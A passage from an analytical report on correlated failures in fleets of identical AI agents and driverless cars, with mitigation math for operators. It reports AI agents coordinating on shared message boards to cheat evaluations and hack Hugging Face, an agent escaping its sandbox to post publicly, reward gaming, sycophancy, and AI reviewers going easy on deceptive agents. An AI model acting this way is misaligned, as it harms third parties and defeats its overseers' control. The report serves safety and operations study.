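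Warnings had worked well in Vaid's experiments, but they were rare here. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had taken over. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. Many agents noted in their reasoning that their actions were wrong or outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

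### Why there is no participation rate and no R

The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they cannot show how many others looked for a way to cheat and gave up, or found the board and ignored it. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the 1,200 agents were between 1.3% and 6% of the fleet. OpenAI had some of the launch figures removed from METR's report.

OpenAI charted the rate at which agents used the board at different levels of reasoning effort. To turn this into a rate for the whole fleet, an outside researcher would need to know how many agents ran at each level. The fleet-wide rate would depend heavily on the mix of tasks and budgets, so it would not apply to a fleet doing other work.

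The reproduction number R is even harder to estimate. Dividing the number of recruits by the number of participants does not help, because the result is almost exactly one for any finished outbreak with a single source, however fast it spread at first. If one agent founded the board and each of the other 1,199 joined because of exactly one earlier member, the average member recruited 1,199/1,200 others.

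To estimate the early R, researchers would need to know which agent's message led each newcomer to join. Many newcomers found the board by searching Artifactory, and others had probably read dozens of messages before acting. The number of agents that could still join also kept changing, because new agents were launched on July 10 and 11 and the mass stop followed on July 12.

Some of the necessary data exist. METR matched many important messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and rated how much each message changed what its reader did. These data could support a rough map of influence on the board, but the map would omit agents that never used the board.

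Researchers could learn more by giving new copies the same tasks, with a board for some and none for others, and counting how many in each group attacked anything. METR could not run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

### How far the incident applies to other fleets

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Sol's share was larger among the transcripts that mentioned the board. A search found 1,074 of these from the internal model and 122, or 10%, from Sol.

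On those figures, about 62% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. Sol may have been less susceptible, or its agents may have had smaller budgets or run at different times. Because some Sol agents did join, it is hard to attribute the whole incident to one unusual model.

OpenAI had not intended the internal model for release, and had trained it to be especially persistent. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of an OpenAI product. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

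These results are good reasons not to apply the July figures to agents that customers use. In a fleet, a hundredfold reduction per agent could reduce the total by more than a hundredfold, because fewer agents would start a board and fewer would join it. But OpenAI does not say whether the agents in this experiment could read messages from others that were already cheating, the condition that mattered most in July. Developers also run large fleets of unreleased models inside their own companies, where a safeguard in the product gives no protection.

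OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers to coincide, and describes the agents mainly as cheats looking for solutions. METR puts more weight on the scale of the agents' cooperation and their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group. It also found that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, since they already had a way to obtain the flags.

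The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published the same day, acknowledges that most agents already had the right flag. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and lists agents adopting goals from one another among its four main causes.

"Outlier" fairly describes the attack itself, since there was only one of that size, but it fits the message boards less well. Agents built one board in May and at least two on July 8, and researchers told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. These events were not independent, because the July agents ran on a model that had trained while the first board existed. But an operator should expect a tendency present in every copy to appear repeatedly.

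The investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt. METR only outlines it, so outside researchers cannot test how much the wording contributed to the incident.

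### AI reviewers of AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. If Sol tends to overlook problems with this kind of behaviour, the reviewing agents shared that weakness with some of the agents they reviewed.

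METR saw signs of this. The reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, also running on Sol, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The reviewers also made more ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case of a reviewer lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

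The totals are more reliable than the accounts of motive. The message count comes mostly from simple text searches. To check whether its transcripts were complete, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Because one message remained untraced, agents outside the data could have written up to 4.7% of the messages. The figures of 700 attackers and 90% both depend on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part.

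## Fleet-wide faults in driverless cars and chatbot updates

Outsiders cannot calculate what share of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack, because OpenAI has not published how many it launched. Driverless cars are much better documented. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs thousands of cars on the same driving software. It publishes how many miles they drive, and US regulators require it to report their crashes.

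### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety page compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts in this table follow from the page's percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
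|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges, calculated from the counts, cover only random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes and assume that the crashes are independent. Even if crashes clustered as much as the dropouts from autonomous mode that Pan and colleagues analysed, the range for injury crashes would widen only to about 78% to 86%.

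The human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty. Waymo calculates it from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison does not use the correction and still shows a reduction of 82%, so the overall result does not depend on the correction.

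The human benchmark also explains most of the difference between cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49.

The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many people drive old cars. Waymo has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. It cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

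Waymo has a stake in these results, and its researchers developed much of the method. But the crash reports are mandatory, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, also provides some outside support in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It examined crash reports, judged which crashes a human driver would have had to report to the police, and counted 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

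### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the company detected the first dark traffic lights at about noon, and its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except in areas still without power.

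Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, or about two stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both refer to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. According to the filing, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but it gives no figure for a normal Saturday.

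More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo counted 62 cases in which staff or tow trucks had to fetch the car. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have stopped at most once for every four crossings.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because cancelling rides did not remove the stalled cars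 from the streets.

In this report's terms, the blackout caused both a system failure, because Waymo lost its taxi service in the city, and incidents, because the stalled cars harmed people who had nothing to do with the service.

The dark traffic lights led many cars to send confirmation requests at once, more than the remote workers had time to answer promptly. A test of one car at one dark light would probably have gone well, because a worker would have answered quickly. Waymo says it set up the confirmation rule during its early deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

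As a fleet grows, such a rule can become a fault. Suppose 20 workers can each answer one request a minute, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. With 150 cars, about 15 requests arrive each minute and the workers keep up. With 800 cars running the same software, the workers can still release only 20 cars a minute, which keeps about 200 moving. The other 600 stand still, and each waits about half an hour.

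It is unclear how close Waymo was to its limit. KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. But SFCTA says Waymo declined at the same hearing to give its ratio of operators to cars.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone would. He noticed some Waymo cars blocking others in pictures of the jams. To clear such a jam, someone has to release the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

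Waymo responded by adding a fleet-wide alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It also gave the fleet a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Waymo said it had improved its staffing for large incidents too, but would not say by how much. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings argues that the outage shows a need to regulate remote assistance.

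Waymo had received a smaller warning on June 8, 2025, during another emergency in San Francisco. Dispatchers called its hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

The freeway fault did not depend on an overloaded service. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past ramp-closure signs and into lanes where construction crews were working. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May.

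Waymo restricted freeway driving and in June issued a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect that obliges a manufacturer to correct it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that the recall covered all 3,871 cars with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, or about 300 cars for each recorded case. All the recalled cars had the weakness, though most had never met the trigger. The cars kept driving on city streets.

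The construction-zone recall was Waymo's second in just over a month (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026) and its sixth overall by AutoConnectedCar's count (*Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries*, 2026).

Waymo cars continued to enter work zones after the repairs. In November, three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. The DMV called the cars' repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last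 until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that this affected five of the company's 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year.

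After failures in four cars, the whole fleet lost access to freeways. Because the cars run identical software, one car's mistake is good evidence about how the others will drive, so the safe response is to stop every copy from doing the same thing. If four human drivers had made the same mistakes, no regulator would have banned everyone else, because one person's mistake is poor evidence about another person's driving. An operator can therefore lose a service across its whole fleet after even a few isolated failures.

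Three entries into one closure also show how failures of identical copies cluster. A closure stays in place for hours, so after one car misreads it, the next can encounter the same closure and misread it too.

Public figures don't show how often this happened per mile, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage alongside these cases. There is also no benchmark for how often human drivers enter closed work zones.

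### How both records can be true

Waymo's comparison leaves out almost all of these faults. It covers city streets, so the freeway cases do not count, and a stalled car counts only if it is in a crash. The 1,593 stops in San Francisco therefore added nothing to the injury rate unless somebody was hurt in a collision, nor did the delay to the ambulance.

Counting the stops would not help much if they were averaged in the same way. Spread over 271.3 million miles, they come to one every 170,000 miles. If each of the 829 cars drove 100 miles during the outage, which is only a guess, there was one stop every 52 miles. A fleet that stops that often is barely usable, but the average over all 271.3 million miles makes it look reliable.

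The same dilution would affect crashes. Suppose the blackout had also caused ten injury crashes in one evening. The city would have treated that as an emergency, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

An average failure rate per mile ignores when the failures happened. Timing matters little for isolated crashes, because two crashes in different cities do about as much harm on the same day as on different days. It matters more for stalled cars, because one tow truck can remove a single car, but hundreds of stalls in one evening can overwhelm the tow trucks, the remote workers and the emergency hotline at once.

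Hundreds of millions of miles are also plenty for estimating the rate of ordinary crashes, but Waymo has operated a large fleet in San Francisco through only one blackout of this size. With a single event, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it.

Caution may have contributed to both results. A car that waits when its software is uncertain is less likely to hit someone, but if a blackout makes hundreds of cars uncertain at once, they all wait in the streets. An engineer who looked only at crashes per mile might make the cars even more cautious, and so make traffic worse in the next blackout.

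An operator needs at least two measures to see both kinds of failure. One is the failure rate per mile or per task. The other is the largest number of copies that failed within a short period, such as an hour, and what they had in common. San Francisco asked the Public Utilities Commission to give cities the number, duration and location of stoppages, which would allow the second calculation. Companies already report these details to the commission, but Waymo claims they are confidential. Waymo released the December totals voluntarily, without the durations.

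### A ChatGPT update that changed every copy

The San Francisco blackout was an outside event, but a developer can also cause a fleet-wide fault by changing the model. One well-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

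Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive.

The trial with users was a form of staged release. It failed to catch the fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score better both in training and in the trial.

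OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on April 29, about five days after the release began.

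OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. This is an upper limit on how many were exposed to the change, since not all of them used this model on those days. It is not a count of people harmed, since many answers would have been harmless. OpenAI has not published how many conversations the change affected.

Unlike the failure during the blackout, this fault needed no unusual condition. Every copy's behavior changed as soon as it received the update, but each answer was only a little worse than before. A single flattering answer is harder to notice than a stalled car because it looks much like an ordinary polite one. The change became clear only when many people compared their experiences.

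OpenAI could reverse the update fairly easily because it still had the old model. It could replace every copy, but it could not undo decisions people had already made on the updated model's advice.

### What carries over to other agents

The queue in San Francisco is probably the most useful example for operators of agents, because many of these operators also rely on people to approve unusual actions. Suppose one task in 1,000 in the example fleet of 10,000 agents needs approval, and each approval takes two minutes. One person can handle the resulting 200 requests a day in less than seven hours. If a shared trigger makes 8,000 agents ask at once, approving the requests takes 267 hours, or a full working day for about 33 people. An operator who staffs for the average day would keep up with requests until this happened.

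The crash figures apply much less well to general-purpose agents. Driving is a bounded task in which cars do roughly the same thing in every city, injuries are easy to define, and human drivers provide a benchmark. A general-purpose agent may both write software and process payments, and that work has no close equivalent to a mile driven. Waymo's 82% shows that a large fleet of identical copies can have a low rate of serious failures, but it is not evidence that agents in general are safer than people.

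Geography also limits how many cars a local failure can affect. The power failure reached 829 cars, while those in Phoenix and Los Angeles could keep driving. But agents that depend on one database or one model provider can all lose access to it at once, wherever their users are.

A car can also fail fairly safely by leaving traffic and parking, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that the definition should include a minimum standard, since a car that pauses in a busy lane has not reached safety. The goal is still clear for a car, whereas the safe place for an agent to stop depends on its task. An agent can abandon a draft at any point, but stopping halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

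Car companies have to tell regulators about their failures. Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal road-safety agency, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced stricter state rules in April. Waymo's permit specifies where its cars may drive, so the DMV could also bar them from freeways while still allowing them on city streets. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is detailed and candid, but the company chose what to include and left out the number of affected conversations, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

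## Limiting how many copies fail before a fault is stopped

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished removing it the following Tuesday. When a fault is already in a fleet, the expected number of failures before the operator stops it is

N × r × T

where N is the number of copies with the fault, r is how often each of them fails, and T is the time the operator takes to notice the fault and act. Suppose an update makes the example fleet of 10,000 agents fail on one task in 1,000. The fleet does 200,000 tasks a day, so it has 200 failures a day, or 400 if the operator takes two days to stop it. If failures also spread from copy to copy and R is below 1, the total can be up to 1/(1 − R) times as large.

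| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | N, while a change is new | Slower updates, including repairs |
| Separate groups | The N that one fault can reach, and R | Duplicate services, less cooperation |
| Limits on rate and spending | r, for harmful actions | Delays at busy times |
| Automatic pauses | T | Monitoring and false alarms |
| Different models | The N with the same weakness | More testing, perhaps a weaker second model |

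Because the terms multiply, cutting N, r and T to a tenth each would reduce 400 failures to 0.4.

### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a few copies, called a canary, and extends it to the rest only if those few do well. If 100 of the example agents run the new version for a day, they complete 2,000 tasks. That gives an 86% chance of revealing a one-in-1,000 fault, which would cause two failures on average, compared with 200 if the whole fleet ran the new version for the day. The chance of revealing a one-in-a-million fault is only 0.2%. Raising it to 95% would require three million tasks, which would take 100 agents more than four years and the whole fleet 15 days.

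A second stage helps catch moderately rare faults. A one-in-10,000 fault has an 18% chance of appearing on the first day. If 1,000 agents run the new version on the second day, the chance that the fault appears by the end of that day rises to 89%. The one-in-a-million fault still has only a 2% chance of appearing by then.

These figures assume that the old version never fails in the same way. If it fails on one task in 1,000 and the new version fails on two, the trial group would average four failures a day instead of two. But the old version would have four or more on about one day in seven by chance, so the operator would need a longer trial to tell the two versions apart.

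*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding before a trial what result will stop it and who has the authority to stop it. It also rules out letting an agent modify itself during the trial, because the agent on trial would no longer be the version that passed the earlier tests. An operator can restrict the trial agents' permissions as well as their number. Agents that can only draft refunds can't pay the wrong person, but their trial reveals less about what they would do with access to the money.

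*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how one company replaced the system behind a conversational assistant. The new system first ran on replayed requests while the old one answered users. It then handled a small share of live requests, and the company would switch back to the old system immediately if something went wrong. After that, the company extended the new system by region and language.

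A small trial can reveal failures that tests miss and keep their number low, but the operator can't always undo them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that works unaided for long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned such failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly, but six later record-setting entries in the project's contest cite it.

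### Triggers that arrive after the trial

In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, although the underlying fault had passed a staged release months earlier. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to software released in February, which defined 21 inputs for its detection rules but supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value for the 21st input, as the test rules and the first four released rules did. On July 19 a new rule checked that input for a specific value, so the software tried to read data that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

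According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new software first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not release its detection rules in stages. A faulty rule was live for 78 minutes on July 19, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. On July 29, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

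The staged release in February could not have revealed the fault, because no rule yet used the 21st value. Staging the rule in July would almost certainly have revealed it, since machines crashed soon after receiving the rule. Operators of agents therefore need to stage new instructions, tools, permissions and data sources as carefully as new models.

CrowdStrike now releases rules to successively larger groups, with a waiting period between them, and lets customers choose when to receive them. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that machines can now detect repeated crashes and recover without human help, and that customers can set a separate schedule for their most critical machines. Releasing rules in stages delays protection for some machines, and CrowdStrike had designed these rules to arrive quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

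Google Cloud had a similar failure on June 12, 2025. Google said it had released the faulty code region by region from May 29, but that the code would not run until someone changed a policy (quoted in Willison, 2025). The two-week rollout therefore spread a dormant fault across regions (Hochstein, 2025, *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*), and the policy change then triggered it everywhere at once (Congdon, 2025, *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*).

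Even a change meant to protect a system can make many copies fail at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025 after sending out settings meant to improve security or detect bots. The settings reached hundreds of data centres almost instantly. One outage lasted over two hours, and the other affected about 28% of the applications behind the network for 25 minutes. Cloudflare now releases most settings gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Gradual release can also fail, as in another incident where Google Cloud found that gaps in its safety checks had let a change roll out faster than planned.

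Conditions can change without any update from the operator. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) warns that a version that passed on earlier work may not cope with current work, because users bring new agents, tools and habits. Conditions can also shift during the trial itself, which distorts the comparison between versions, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026). An operator can reduce this distortion by running both versions at once and assigning tasks to them at random, but the trial still won't reveal a fault whose trigger first appears the following month.

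### Separate groups

Groups are separate if agents in different groups share no credentials, cannot exchange messages and cannot write to the same service. Suppose the operator divides the example fleet into 100 groups of 100. At R = 1.5, a large outbreak reaches about 5,800 agents in the undivided fleet, but about 58 if failures cannot leave a group.

Reducing contact between agents also lowers R. If each failed agent is in contact with ten others, and each of those has a 9% chance of failing as a result, R is 0.9 and each initial failure results in an average of ten failures, including the first. If each is in contact with only five others, R is 0.45 and the average is 1.8.

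Neither change affects how often failures start, so the example fleet still has one every five days. The four Claude copies that attacked the same company were each working alone and did not try to coordinate, so separating them further would not have helped with the weakness they shared.

Separate services make outages smaller but more frequent. If all 10,000 agents share one database that fails once a year, each failure halts all of them. If each group of 100 agents has its own database, and each database fails once a year, there are about two outages a week, each halting 100 agents. The average loss is the same, but an organisation can cope with the small outages far more easily. However, it has to pay for 100 databases, and a faulty update can still disable all of them unless the operator rolls it out in stages.

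Cloudflare has begun running independent copies of its services for different groups of customers, and some changes reach users of the free service first. It started more than 50 releases of one such system in a week, so updates can still be frequent when they are released in stages.

Separation fails when the operator overlooks a connection, as OpenAI did with Artifactory. It also keeps agents from reusing one another's results and from receiving the kind of warnings that greatly reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments.

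### Limits on rate and spending

Suppose a fault makes each of the shop's 500 refund agents issue a $50 refund every minute. Together they would pay out $1.5 million in an hour. A limit of five refunds an hour per agent would reduce this to $125,000, and a limit of 1,000 an hour for the whole shop would reduce it to $50,000. The shop needs the overall limit because the total loss possible under a per-agent limit grows with the number of agents.

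These limits also delay legitimate work. If the shop recalls a popular product, thousands of valid refunds may reach the limit, and customers will have to wait. Limits also do little to prevent harm from a single action, such as publishing the customer database.

An operator can also limit computing budgets. Smaller budgets might have kept some of OpenAI's agents off the message board in July, but they would also have stopped some agents from solving difficult tasks.

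### Automatic pauses

Operators usually notice a crash quickly, whereas an agent that breaks its rules may appear to be working normally.

| Fault | Time to detect or stop it |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud outage, 2025 | 10 minutes to find the cause, 40 to switch off the faulty code |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw it |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | 11 days from the new message board to detection |
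| Claude test runs, 2026 | about 3 months for one incident, about 7 for another |

The Google Cloud times come from TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Recovery took longer than stopping the fault, and one large region needed about two hours and 40 minutes.

For Claude, almost all the delay was in detecting the problem. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the same day it began its review and found suspicious transcripts. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its systems would ever have caught the problem unprompted.

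If an automatic pause cut T from 11 days to one hour, the one-in-1,000 fault in the example fleet would cause about eight failures instead of 2,200. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

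OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring used in its investigation with hindsight about this incident, so an unfamiliar kind of failure may take longer to detect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

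False alarms also waste working time. If a monitor wrongly flags one task in 10,000, the example fleet has 20 false alarms a day. Pausing one agent for half an hour each time loses a negligible ten agent-hours a day, but pausing the whole fleet each time could stop all work for ten hours a day. It is therefore usually better to pause the smallest group that could contain the fault, and to pause more agents only if the evidence suggests a shared cause.

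An operator might also let AI agents respond to alarms and attempt repairs. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but predicts that agents will eventually make some complex failure worse before a person steps in. A simple pause is less likely to make a failure worse than an attempted repair. If the repairing agents run on the same model as the failing ones, they may also share the weakness that caused the failure.

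### Different models and different evidence

Suppose half of the example fleet runs on a second model. Each model has its own rare trigger, which occurs about once in 110 years and makes 80% of that model's copies fail. Then 4,000 agents fail together about once in 55 years, instead of 8,000 about once in 110 years. The average number of failures stays the same, but the largest event is half the size. This assumes that the two models have different weaknesses. In the experiments on joint failure, changing the model reduced the overlap in failures, but much of it remained.

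An operator who splits a fleet evenly between two models has to test and maintain both, and gathers only half as much experience of each. If the second model causes isolated failures three times as often as the first, the fleet has twice as many as it would with the first model alone. Giving some agents a separate source of evidence may be cheaper than giving them another model, but it requires extra queries and doesn't protect against a weakness in the weights they share.

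A second model can also be useful in an emergency. According to the security training organisation SANS, commercial frontier models refused to analyse the data from the Hugging Face attack because their safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. This also kept the attack data and the credentials in it on the company's systems, according to a comment quoting Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The second model helped because it had different restrictions, and it would have been useful even if it had made the same mistakes as the commercial models.

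### Stopping every copy at once

Stopping the whole fleet limits N × r × T whatever the cause of the fault, but it also removes a service that people may need. Suppose a suspected fault would cause eight failures an hour at $1,000 each, and halting the fleet costs $2,000 an hour in lost work. Halting is worthwhile if the fault is more than 25% likely to be real. If the agents handle emergency calls, people could die during an hour without them, so the operator needs a replacement ready before it can safely halt the fleet.

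Cloudflare has chosen fallbacks in advance for its critical services. If new settings are unreadable, a service keeps the last settings that worked. If there are none, it either carries on with reduced functions or stops, whichever would do less harm. An operator of agents could similarly return to the previous model, hand urgent tasks to people and suspend the rest.

A switch that can stop every copy is a shared cause of failure. If it trips by mistake once a year, the example fleet goes from one fleet-wide failure in 110 years to about one a year. A mistaken halt will usually do less harm than 8,000 agents acting wrongly, but the operator should still count it as a failure. Restarting is also risky, because 10,000 agents that resume together may overload the services they use.

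The switch can also fail when the operator needs it. Cloudflare secured its infrastructure with its own products, so a network outage could cut engineers off from the tools they needed to fix it. The company has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. This work and the changes to how it releases settings took more than six months.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

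Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and strengthened the isolation of high-risk work. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is developing a way to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, and is clarifying who may stop an activity and who may approve restarting it.

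The changes were expensive, although OpenAI has not published a total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million. Forlini wrote on August 18 that it was hard to say whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published its technical report. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not a direct reaction to the incident alone; it had also found that its Astra model might pose a critical cybersecurity risk.

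Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training, and moving to stronger isolation. Anthropic now asks outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the permitted targets, and confirm that each task has a solution. A task with no solution could trigger the same fault in many copies at once. Checking for solutions helps prevent this, and isolation limits what the copies can do if it happens.

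Much of Anthropic's security work began before the July disclosures. Starting in April, it retired some shared internal services and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners.

Anthropic had also repaired some weaknesses during training, before it deployed any copies. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. Some flawed tasks stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

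### When identical copies are an advantage

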